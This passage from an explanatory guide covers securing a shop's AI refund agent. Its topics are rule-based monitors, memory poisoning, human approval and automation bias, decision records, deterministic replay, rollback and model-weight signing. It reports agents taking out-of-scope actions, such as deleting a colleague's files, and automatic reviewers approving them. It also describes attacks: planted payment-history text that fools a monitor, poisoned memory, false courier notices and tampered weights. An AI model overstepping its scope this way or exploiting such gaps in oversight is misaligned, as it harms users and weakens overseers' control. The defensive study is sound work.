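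At a rate of 29.3%, the shop would have about 2,900 false alarms a day. The recordings in the study contained no approvals, so any rule requiring approval raised an alarm on every action it covered. A shop that records approvals could have fewer false alarms. Because the study used only recordings, it measured how often the rules raised false alarms, not how many tasks would fail if the rules blocked actions. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting cases for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

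More specific rules reduced false alarms. A rule that fired only on payments to an unknown recipient flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44% for a rule covering all payments, but it caught 70% of successful attacks instead of 79%. An attacker could defeat the narrower rule by planting text that looked like an entry in the payment history. One such line made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged.

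The researchers fixed this by accepting a recipient only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and detection and false alarms didn't change. The shop takes the customer's identity from the login session for the same reason. The fix doesn't help if the attacker controls the database behind the lookup.

### Instructions that wait in memory

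Some agents save notes for later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into those notes. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that the harm can happen later than the insertion and in a different part of the system. Today's message can therefore pass a check while the agent follows text from a message it read weeks ago. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads such text every time it starts, and expects screening at the start of a session to become more common.

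If a customer writes that the shop has agreed to refund all their future orders without checks, and the agent saves this in a note as fact, the runtime should store the untrusted label with the note and restore it whenever the note is loaded. A summary needs the same label as the text it summarises, even if another of the shop's agents wrote the summary. Anthropic warns that treating a sub-agent's output as more trustworthy than the raw text gives attackers another way to attack.

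The refund agent can avoid most of this by keeping no free-text memory. Earlier refunds are in the database, and staff can record special agreements in a field the agent can read but not change. If an agent needs notes, the shop should save the source and date of each one so staff can find and delete everything that came from a hostile message.

### What the shop can build and what stays unsolved

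Keeping untrusted text from choosing the tool, the order or the recipient is a custom control. Interpreters, labels and rule checks all exist, and if the shop joins them correctly, untrusted text can't make these choices whatever the model outputs. The shop has to label every input, preserve the labels through every step and make sure no call can bypass the check. Even CaMeL, a research system built for this purpose, lost labels, so the shop should put a harmless test instruction in each input, including order notes and tool results, and confirm that it triggers no call.

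Preventing a model from ever confusing instructions with the untrusted data it reads alongside them is an unsolved problem. Training and detectors only make failures rarer. Verifying that an untrusted value is true is also unsolved, so even a flawless label system would fail in the six glasses case.

The refund agent needs less planning than most agents, so a developer can write its steps once, in the order of the kettle example, and use a model only to answer the yes-or-no question and draft the reply. The shop then needs no planner that could rebuild an unsafe agent inside its own program. It loses few tasks because most refunds follow the same path, and staff can handle unusual requests and partial refunds. This doesn't work for an agent that must work out its steps from the documents it reads, and choosing between security and usefulness remains much harder for such agents.

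## Put human approval where it can work

The shop now sends a lot of work to its staff: refunds above €50, refunds after the day's total passes €1,000, partial refunds, and payments with an unclear outcome. This assumes the person who receives a case can judge it.

Human approval is a custom control. The shop can use existing staff logins and work queues, but for each task it has to decide which actions need approval, who should give it and what that person needs to see. For example, a refund clerk needs the delivery record, and someone approving a database change needs to know which tables it alters. Approval can ensure that a named employee has consented to every refund above €50, but no known design guarantees that the employee decides correctly.

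### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

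You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether reviewers are careful. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and 6% of the harmless ones approves about 93% overall. So does a reviewer who refuses 7% of requests at random, but that reviewer also approves about 93% of the dangerous ones. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a high approval rate may be correct.

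Two other production figures have similar limits. The sandbox's 84% cut in permission requests doesn't measure whether users read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, but the test included only 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

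Users' other choices are better evidence of fatigue. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to user review. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

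### What reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it persists when people use AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

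The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did realistic work. Developers protecting their own systems might therefore catch more than 13.6%. The decline during a session is still a concern for the shop because its staff would see similar requests all day.

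In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven. When a model let some actions through and asked about the rest, participants blocked 54%.

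A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since few people would mind an agent calling the airport to confirm a flight. But a rule set to "ask" only postpones the decision. If the shop never wants the agent to pay a new bank account, it should prohibit such payments.

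Reviewing finished work is hard too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

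In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but often the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. The shop should therefore put the decisive comparison on the approval screen, so tired staff don't have to think of it.

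### When a model does the reviewing

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers. The testers approved 800 of those 937. They stopped only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to just 943.

Automatic reviewers do much worse when an action is wrong only because of a limit that nobody wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, which approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the permitted scope. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from an experiment, and the agent also tried to delete a colleague's files.

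For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the tool results contained the relevant limit. When the researchers added the limits and repeated the decisions, reviewers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. Stronger models did not consistently help. In 384 new runs with the limits written into the task, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. These limits were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and an operator's own rules may not be. Still, writing down the scope looks like a better first step than switching to a stronger reviewer.

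Anthropic differs from Yang and colleagues on what a reviewer should see. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations so that neither an attacker nor the agent can persuade the reviewer. But a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job. With the limits written down, reviewers missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results and 4% when they could. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by giving its reviewer the customer, price and delivery status from the database, but no free text from the customer or agent.

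A reviewer's finding also has to affect the outcome. In one test with written limits, Codex's reviewer gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. In the shop, a fixed rule should refuse any action the reviewer finds "not authorised".

### An approval step for the shop

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple order for these decisions. Software first blocks prohibited actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The shop could sort its actions like this:

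| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Value or outside effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up this customer's order | Nothing to undo | None | Automatic |
| Reply to this customer | No | One customer reads it | Automatic, with a fixed recipient |
| Refund up to €50 within every limit | Not reliably | Small payment | Automatic |
| Partial refund | Not reliably | Amount depends on the customer's claim | Refund desk |
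| Refund above €50, or one that takes the day's total past €1,000 | Not reliably | Larger single or combined loss | Supervisor |
| Payout to a new bank account | Rarely | Money may go to a stranger | Prohibited |

Reversibility alone would be a poor guide, since the shop can't unsend any reply. After ranking the actions, the shop can set up the approval itself:

1. Name the approvers. Each shift needs a supervisor and a deputy who understand refunds and have no personal interest in the case.
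2. Show the exact action and its evidence. The refund service supplies the order, amount and payee from its own records, and the screen labels the customer's account as a claim. It also shows whether the shop can undo the action.
3. Set an expiry. An approval might last ten minutes and cover one order, amount and payee. The refund service rechecks the order before paying.
4. Decide what happens if nobody answers. After two hours the request goes to the deputy, and at the end of the day the service refuses the payment. Staff still have to answer the customer, because a missed deadline doesn't make the claim false.
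5. Record the approver, the information on the screen, the decision and the reason.

Claude Code has a similar rule for escalation. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, its automatic reviewer passes control to a person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software stops it.

For agents that run commands, the evidence should include the command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user-requested database update that also deleted three tables. The deletions weren't apparent from the command, but the approver received a short report of the changes, which showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB.

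The shop should also be wary of an "always allow" button. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. It also recommends separate ways to refuse one action and to reject the agent's whole approach.

Finally, the shop has to test its reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need to be evaluated directly. The shop could add refund requests it knows are wrong to the normal queue, block their payment and count how many of them staff approve. This measures how well staff catch bad requests, which the overall approval rate doesn't.

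### The 23rd refund

Suppose a fraudster controls many customer accounts and claims €45 from each. Every refund is below €50 and belongs to a different order, so the first 22 go through automatically:

22 × €45 = €990.

The 23rd would bring the day's total to €1,035, so the refund service holds it for a supervisor. If the screen shows only "Refund €45 for this order?", the supervisor has no reason to refuse. A more useful screen would be:

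```
Limit:    staff review refunds once the day's total passes €1,000
Action:   refund €45 to the original card
Effect:   the day's total rises from €990 to €1,035
Pattern:  22 earlier refunds of €45; 19 accounts opened this week
Missing:  photographs for 20 of the 23 claims
```

The supervisor can open each earlier refund from this screen. The pattern might still be innocent, for example if a courier dropped a pallet of €45 lamps. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to pay this refund, refuse it or hold all similar claims while someone investigates.

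Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested screens for this kind of problem, where an action looks acceptable until someone connects it to earlier ones. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens:

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
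| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the evidence. The last screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so staff who rarely see fraud may do worse. The last two screens failed equally often when the problem depended on several linked steps, so the shop's supervisor needs access to the individual refunds as well as the summary.

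The hard budget allows only 22 more refunds of €45 after the first 22. At 33.2 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 12 minutes. Reviewing one action for each of the shop's 10,000 daily messages at that speed would take 92 hours, which is a day's work for nearly 12 people on eight-hour shifts.

A fraudster who keeps refunds to €990 a day stays under the daily threshold and can take €29,700 in 30 days without the supervisor reviewing any of it. The shop should therefore also send cases to staff when a monthly total looks unusual, and have staff check a random sample of automatic refunds.

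### Approve each action, or set limits and intervene

A person who reviews individual actions can stop harm before it happens and notice facts that no rule covers. In Yan's study, this kind of review also blocked the most unrequested actions. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether that oversight still works.

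Mehta and Agarwal object that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. They prefer to restrict the environment so that many more actions are safe to run without approval. Anthropic's sandbox is based on similar reasoning, and its experienced users often let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong.

How well they supervise is less clear. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Resilient Cyber considers this a deliberate change of strategy, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These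 figures can't show how good the supervision is, because a turn without an interruption may contain good work or an unnoticed error.

Despite their opposing slogans, both sides favor human review when the stakes are high. Mehta and Agarwal keep it for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Anthropic has made automatic review the default on most of its plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The two sides disagree mostly about other actions, where the best choice depends on whether someone can notice a mistake in time to undo it.

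Intervention suits a coding agent that edits files in a sandbox, where the developer can watch its progress and restore an earlier version. Small refunds can go out too fast for anyone to step in, so they need hard limits. Individual approval works best for rare decisions that a person can judge from the evidence on one screen, such as a large refund or the deletion of a customer's account.

Approving each action separately may not work for long tasks with dozens of steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, then can intervene as it works. The user makes one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. But a plan can't cover everything the agent will find, so the runtime should still enforce its limits and require new approval before any consequential action outside the plan.

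## Record decisions so that they can be explained and undone

Suppose an auditor asks in March why the shop refunded €38 for a kettle in December. The refund record is in the workflow, the verdict is in the policy engine, the payment is with the payment provider, and the customer's message is in an inbox. By March the shop may have changed its prompt, rules and model. A decision record collects these items, along with the prompt, rules and model used, at the time of the decision, while they are still easy to find.

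### A record for one refund

Graventure lists 17 fields for such a record. A shorter version for the kettle might look like this, with the digests cut to four characters:

```
Record      kettle-refund-1, 1 December 2026, 10:14:07
Request     refund for a damaged kettle, order K-104
Text read   customer's message   digest 9f2c   from the customer
            order K-104          digest 41ab   from the shop's database
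Model       provider, model name and version; temperature 0
            answer: "damaged: yes"
Prompt      version 12           digest c07e
Rules       version 31           digest 5d90   verdict: allow
Approval    not required (within €50 and the daily limits)
Tool call   request_refund, order K-104, €38
Result      10:14:08  sent to the payment provider
            10:14:38  no confirmation, outcome unknown
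            10:14:39  sent again with the same key; one payment confirmed
Depends on  no other agent's decision
```

The parts are all mature. Any programming language can compute a digest, any database can store the record, and the shop already has a tamper-resistant log to put it in. Koch also points to PROV-O, a web standard for describing how people, activities and data relate. Joining the parts is a custom control, because the shop has to take each value from the system that produced it. For example, the runtime should compute the prompt's digest from the text it sent to the model. If it copies the digest from a settings file, the record may describe a prompt that the agent never used.

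The verdict, the tool call and the result need separate lines in the record. Koch distinguishes between whether the rules allow an action, whether the software has carried it out, whether someone has observed the outcome, and whether that outcome is acceptable. In the kettle's record, the shop had permission to pay at 10:14:08 but had no evidence of a payment until 10:14:39. The record does not establish that the kettle was broken.

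Graventure adds two useful fields. One is a single version number for the whole set of controls, including the approval logic, tool definitions and alarm thresholds, so that the auditor can look up everything in force that day. The other lists text that the agent should have read but didn't. If the order database had been down, the record would show that the order was missing, rather than just a shorter list. For the Azure agent that shut down a machine after three of its five safety checks, the record would have listed the other two checks as missing.

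### What a digest proves

In March the shop recomputes the digest of the stored message. If the whole digest, including 9f2c, is the same as before, the message hasn't changed since the runtime recorded it. The shop must have kept the message itself, because nobody can recover the text from a digest.

A matching digest shows that the message is unchanged, but the customer may have lied when they wrote it. The digest also doesn't prove that the message influenced the model. The runtime can record everything it put into the model's input, but no known method shows in general which parts of the input produced the answer, so this part of the explanation is unsolved.

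One test is to remove the message and run the model again to see whether "yes" becomes "no", but the answer might have changed even with the message left in.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

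The cause is rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

- From left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 three times and ends with 100.
- In pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8. Their sum is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains when a graphics processor (GPU) changes the order in which it adds numbers. A server handles requests from several customers in one batch. If a request is alone, the processor may split each sum among its units to keep them busy. With more requests in the batch, each unit can take whole sums. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can decide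 between them, and everything after that token may differ too.

Different hardware or a new software version can also change the order. A provider may even put a different model behind the same name, which would be a bigger problem for the shop than rounding.

### What exact replay costs

After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines to always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, now offer modes based on this idea. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, an operator can turn on vLLM's mode with one setting, but the mode is still in beta.

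The processor can then no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. This can slow down other customers' requests too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that is handling ten ordinary requests when it receives an eleventh that needs repeatable output. All eleven then have to use the slower routines, and the server's total output falls by 56%. The paper proposes generating text the fast way, then using a repeatable method to check only the requests that need repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size while the model generates its answers, so that the server can keep using most of the fast routines. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the hardware and software and tunes the routines for them.

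| Approach | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: one order for all batch sizes | A 26-second job took 42 to 55 seconds |
| LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025): the same idea, optimised | 34% slower on average |
| Zhao and colleagues: batches of one size | 15–324% more output than vLLM's repeatable mode, but usually less than its default |
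| *EigenAI*: routines tuned for one type of GPU | About 1.8% more delay |

These figures come from different models and machines, so they aren't a basis for ranking the approaches. But they make it hard to argue that repeatable output adds too much overhead in general.

The repeatable modes may not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt and how it reused earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's repeatable mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch doesn't always change the chosen token, and vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Operators should still test the exact model they run.

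Qin and colleagues' own program passed every comparison on seven models, and they proved mathematically that it is repeatable under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The program runs on only one GPU and is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. They also point out that repeatability guarantees little, since a program that always returned zeros would be repeatable too.

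### Replay or reconstruction

Exact replay means running the model again and getting the same output. To replay December's decision in March, the shop would need the same weights, number format, software and type of GPU, because identical output isn't guaranteed if any of these change. It would also need the complete input and, if the temperature was above zero, the random seed. During the replay, the runtime has to supply the recorded tool results and make no live calls, or the replay might issue another refund.

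A shop that runs its own model can set this up as a custom control. With so few messages a minute, a 34% slowdown would hardly matter. If the shop rents a model from a provider, it controls neither the weights nor the hardware. Exact replay after both have changed remains an unsolved problem.

Reconstruction requires less, and it works with any model because the shop never reruns the model. The shop retrieves the exact input, the model's recorded answer, the rules and any approval, then runs the rules again. The policy engine is deterministic, so version 31 must return "allow" for the same facts. If it doesn't, either the record is wrong or something bypassed the engine.

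Graventure recommends promising only reconstruction, on the grounds that language models are inherently non-deterministic. The 1,000 identical answers contradict that claim, but the advice is sound for rented models. Reconstruction is usually enough to answer the auditor's question anyway. Replay is more useful to the shop's engineers, who can remove the customer's message, run the model again and know that any change in the answer came from the edit and not from other people's traffic. This shows them how the model responds to that edit, but doesn't fully explain why it answered yes.

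I would not give up a better rented model just to get replay.

### Decisions that depend on other decisions

The kettle's record ends with "no other agent's decision". Once the delivery agent supplies evidence for refunds, that line must list the records the refund agent relied on. The records then form a graph, with an arrow from each decision to the decisions that relied on it.

Suppose an attacker gets a false notice onto the courier's alerts page, claiming that a lorry accident crushed all parcels on one route. The delivery agent reads it and saves a summary. The refund agent relies on the summary for 12 kettle claims, worth €456 in total, which is well under the daily threshold:

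```
false notice -> summary -> 12 refund decisions -> 10 payments, 2 still queued

-> 12 replies to customers
```

The arrows must show what each step actually used. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace damage without following links that show only the order of steps, because a later step may have nothing to do with the bad source. If those links counted, the shop would have to reopen every refund it made that afternoon.

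### Recovering from the false notice

When the courier announces that there was no accident, the shop can work through the graph:

1. Stop the spread. The shop pauses both agents and revokes the delivery agent's token.
2. Find what depended on the notice. A search for its digest leads to the summary, then to the 12 decisions, the payments and the replies.
3. Keep what has other support. Staff had already checked photographs for three of the paid claims, so those refunds stand.
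4. Reverse what is still reversible. The shop moves the summary to a store that investigators can read but agents can't. It cancels the two queued refunds and returns their €76 to the day's budget.
5. Compensate for the rest. Seven payments, worth €266, relied only on the notice. Staff ask those customers for photographs, correct any wrong replies and write off what the shop can't recover.

Deleting only the notice would leave the summary in place, and the refund agent would keep paying refunds. Wang and colleagues tested a method that resembles steps 2 to 4 but also reruns the agent's affected steps. They used 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, each with a known faulty memory. The method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a model judged what to repair. But the method saved work by repairing less, which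 left more faults in memory. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

The method's test for other support was also lenient. It kept a travel plan that set both a destination and a budget if one sound source supported the destination, even if none supported the budget. The shop has only 12 claims, so a person should check that the photographs support each refund.

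All of this depends on complete links. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that anyone measuring a rollback can count only the dependents they have discovered. If the runtime never recorded that the summary came from the notice, the shop would remove the notice, find nothing else to repair and report complete success.

Searching for suspicious text is a poor substitute for linking each memory entry to its source. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test that planted 30 bad entries in an agent's memory and scored each clean-up method on how many bad entries it removed, how many good ones it kept and how well it stopped the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both scored zero. Detectors that looked only at the content scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact looks like any other fact. Records of where each entry came from worked best, although the same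 developers built both the benchmark and the memory format.

The shop should also keep its records for at least as long as it keeps any note that an agent can still load. In the literature that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 31 of 34 attacks on memory or retrieved documents took effect only when the agent later recalled the planted text.

### Why restoring a backup can make things worse

Returning the agent to a backup from before the notice can erase legitimate changes made since then. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that protected backups restored the agent's files after all eight attacks tested, but each restore in the main test also erased the one legitimate change that the researchers had made since the backup. Backups that the agent could reach failed when the attack destroyed them too.

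A restored agent can also be wrong about the world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans it and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the genuine scan result, the agent may release the malware as verified.

Payments have the opposite problem, because a rollback returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't reverse the payments it has made. Wu and colleagues got an agent built with LangGraph, a popular framework, to pay twice after a rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent tends to word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new. The shop's refund service should therefore keep its refund records and used approvals in its own database, which isn't affected when the agent is rolled back. If the restored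 agent proposes the kettle refund again, the service finds `kettle-refund-1` and returns the old result without paying again.

There is little research on any of this. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 aimed to prevent attacks, while only 14 repaired damaged state and two supported the wider response after an incident. *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. These are counts of publications, so they don't measure how well companies recover in practice. But companies do need to recover, since 79% of enterprise respondents in a 2026 survey cited by Wu and colleagues had reversed something an agent did.

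Recovery inside the shop is a custom control if the runtime records every link and the action is reversible. The shop can only compensate for irreversible actions.

### When the courier has its own agent

Suppose the courier replaces its alerts page with an agent that answers the shop's questions. The false notice is now inside the courier's system, and the shop receives only the answer "damaged in transit". The shop can record that answer, its digest and the courier's signature, but not what the courier's agent read or which prompt and model it used.

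The graph breaks at that point, so when the courier discovers the false notice, it can't see which refunds relied on the answers it gave. The shop can't search for the notice's digest because it never had the notice.

Two companies can fix much of this by agreement. The courier attaches its own record number to every answer and later sends the shop a list of the numbers it has withdrawn. The shop looks them up and starts at step 1. Standard formats such as A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, can carry the tasks and answers, but Koch notes that such protocols don't specify what evidence is enough to act on.

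The shop still has to trust the courier to keep complete records and report its mistakes. A signature proves neither, and the courier's agent may have relied on a third company's agent. Graventure lists a universal record of decisions across agents as unsolved. That seems right, because no method lets one company verify that another has recorded everything.

The shop can at least limit how much money it risks on any one outside answer or alert. With a €200 cap on total refunds that rely on the same answer or alert, it would pay five kettle claims based on the courier's information and send the sixth to staff.

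## Verify the origin of weights you run yourself

The kettle's decision record names a rented model, and the shop must trust the provider about which model answered. If the shop instead downloads a model with 7 billion weights and runs it on its own server to answer the yes-or-no question about damaged goods, it can examine the model file directly. But someone could have altered that file at any point between the training run and the server, and the shop is now responsible for checking for changes.

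### Four claims about one file

A supplier who describes a model as "verified" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes have not changed | A matching digest | Established |
| This publisher released them | A valid signature from the publisher's identity | Established |
| This process made them from these data | For quantization, an exact rebuild; for training, the publisher's signed statement | Custom for quantization, unsolved for training |
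| They contain no hidden behaviour | Tests and audits, which find some cases | Unsolved |

For the first claim, the shop needs to get the expected digest from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If the digest is on the same download page as the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the digest too.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that publishers put claims about a model in signed statements. Each statement identifies its signer and can cover the model's digest, training data or benchmark score. But a signed claim that a model has no backdoor is only as reliable as the signer's tests.

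### How model signing works

A downloaded model is a folder that usually contains several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It may also contain a chat template, which arranges messages into the text the model receives. An attacker who can change any of these may be able to change the model's answers.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI explains the checks:

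1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any model format.
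5. After the download, the shop's software checks the signature and the identity behind it.
6. It recomputes the digests from the files on the shop's disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the shop rejects the model.

With the standard's own tool, the shop's check looks like this:

```
model_signing verify refund-model
    --signature refund-model.sig
    --identity "<the publisher the shop expects>"
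    --identity_provider "<the login service that vouches for it>"
```

The signer's identity is easy to get wrong because anyone can sign a model. Someone who tampers with the weights can sign the result under their own name, and the signature will be valid. The shop therefore has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept.

A publisher can sign weights with its company's existing certificates, a plain key pair or Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

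If someone alters the weights after training but before the publisher signs them, the altered weights will pass every later signature check. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signed statement at publication.

Adoption is uneven. Every model that Nvidia has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's model hub, but describes a prototype, which signed each model during upload using the uploader's login. Such a signature shows who uploaded a model but would not reveal tampering that happened before the upload.

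If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the shop can record the digests at the first download and refuse any other version afterwards. This protects against later changes but not against a bad first copy.

### From the hub to the server

The release gate described earlier checks software before it starts, but in many systems the weights arrive only after that check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies this in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. A gate can check the container image that holds the serving software, but the image usually doesn't include the weights. A helper program downloads them later from an address in the settings.

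The gate can check the address but never receives the file, and the file at that address may change between approval and download.

KServe can deliver a model in four ways. Two of them package the weights as a container image, so a gate can tie its approval to the image's digest, although current gates may need extra configuration. The other two download the weights after approval, so only the program that downloads them can check what arrived.

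Kliukovkin measured what such a check costs. The 14 GB file is the size of the shop's model at 16 bits per weight:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190 s | 2,220 s |
| Compute the digest during the download | 190 s | 2,220 s |
| Compute it in a separate pass afterwards | 204 s | 3,407 s |

Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Computing it in a separate pass added 7.0% for the smaller file and 53.4% for the larger one, which was too big to stay in memory and had to be read from disk again. These times come from one machine with nearby storage and exclude checking a signature, which doesn't take longer for larger models.

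Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download program. The proposal was still under review in July 2026, so an operator's version may not include it. The proposed "enforce" mode prevents the model from starting if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. The "warn" mode starts the model anyway and notifies the operator, which is useful during a migration but doesn't stop attacks.

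The shop should choose "enforce". An attacker could then keep the model offline by damaging the stored file, but staff can process refunds in the meantime.

A valid signature from the right publisher may still belong to the wrong model. An attacker could substitute an older release with a known flaw, or another model that the publisher signed. The shop can prevent both substitutions by adding the weights' exact digests to the signed manifest it already uses for its prompts and rules.

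The file can also change after the check. In KServe, the download program doesn't run again when only the model server restarts, so the server may load a copy that someone has altered since. Insiders are a threat too. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. The shop should give the server read-only access to the weights and recompute the digests before every load. In Kliukovkin's test, a separate pass over 14 GB took about 13 seconds, an acceptable delay at each restart.

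Companies that constantly reload large models may need a faster way to compute digests. Gan and Ghodsi compute them on the GPU as the weights reach its memory. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the type of digest. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has only 1.6 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

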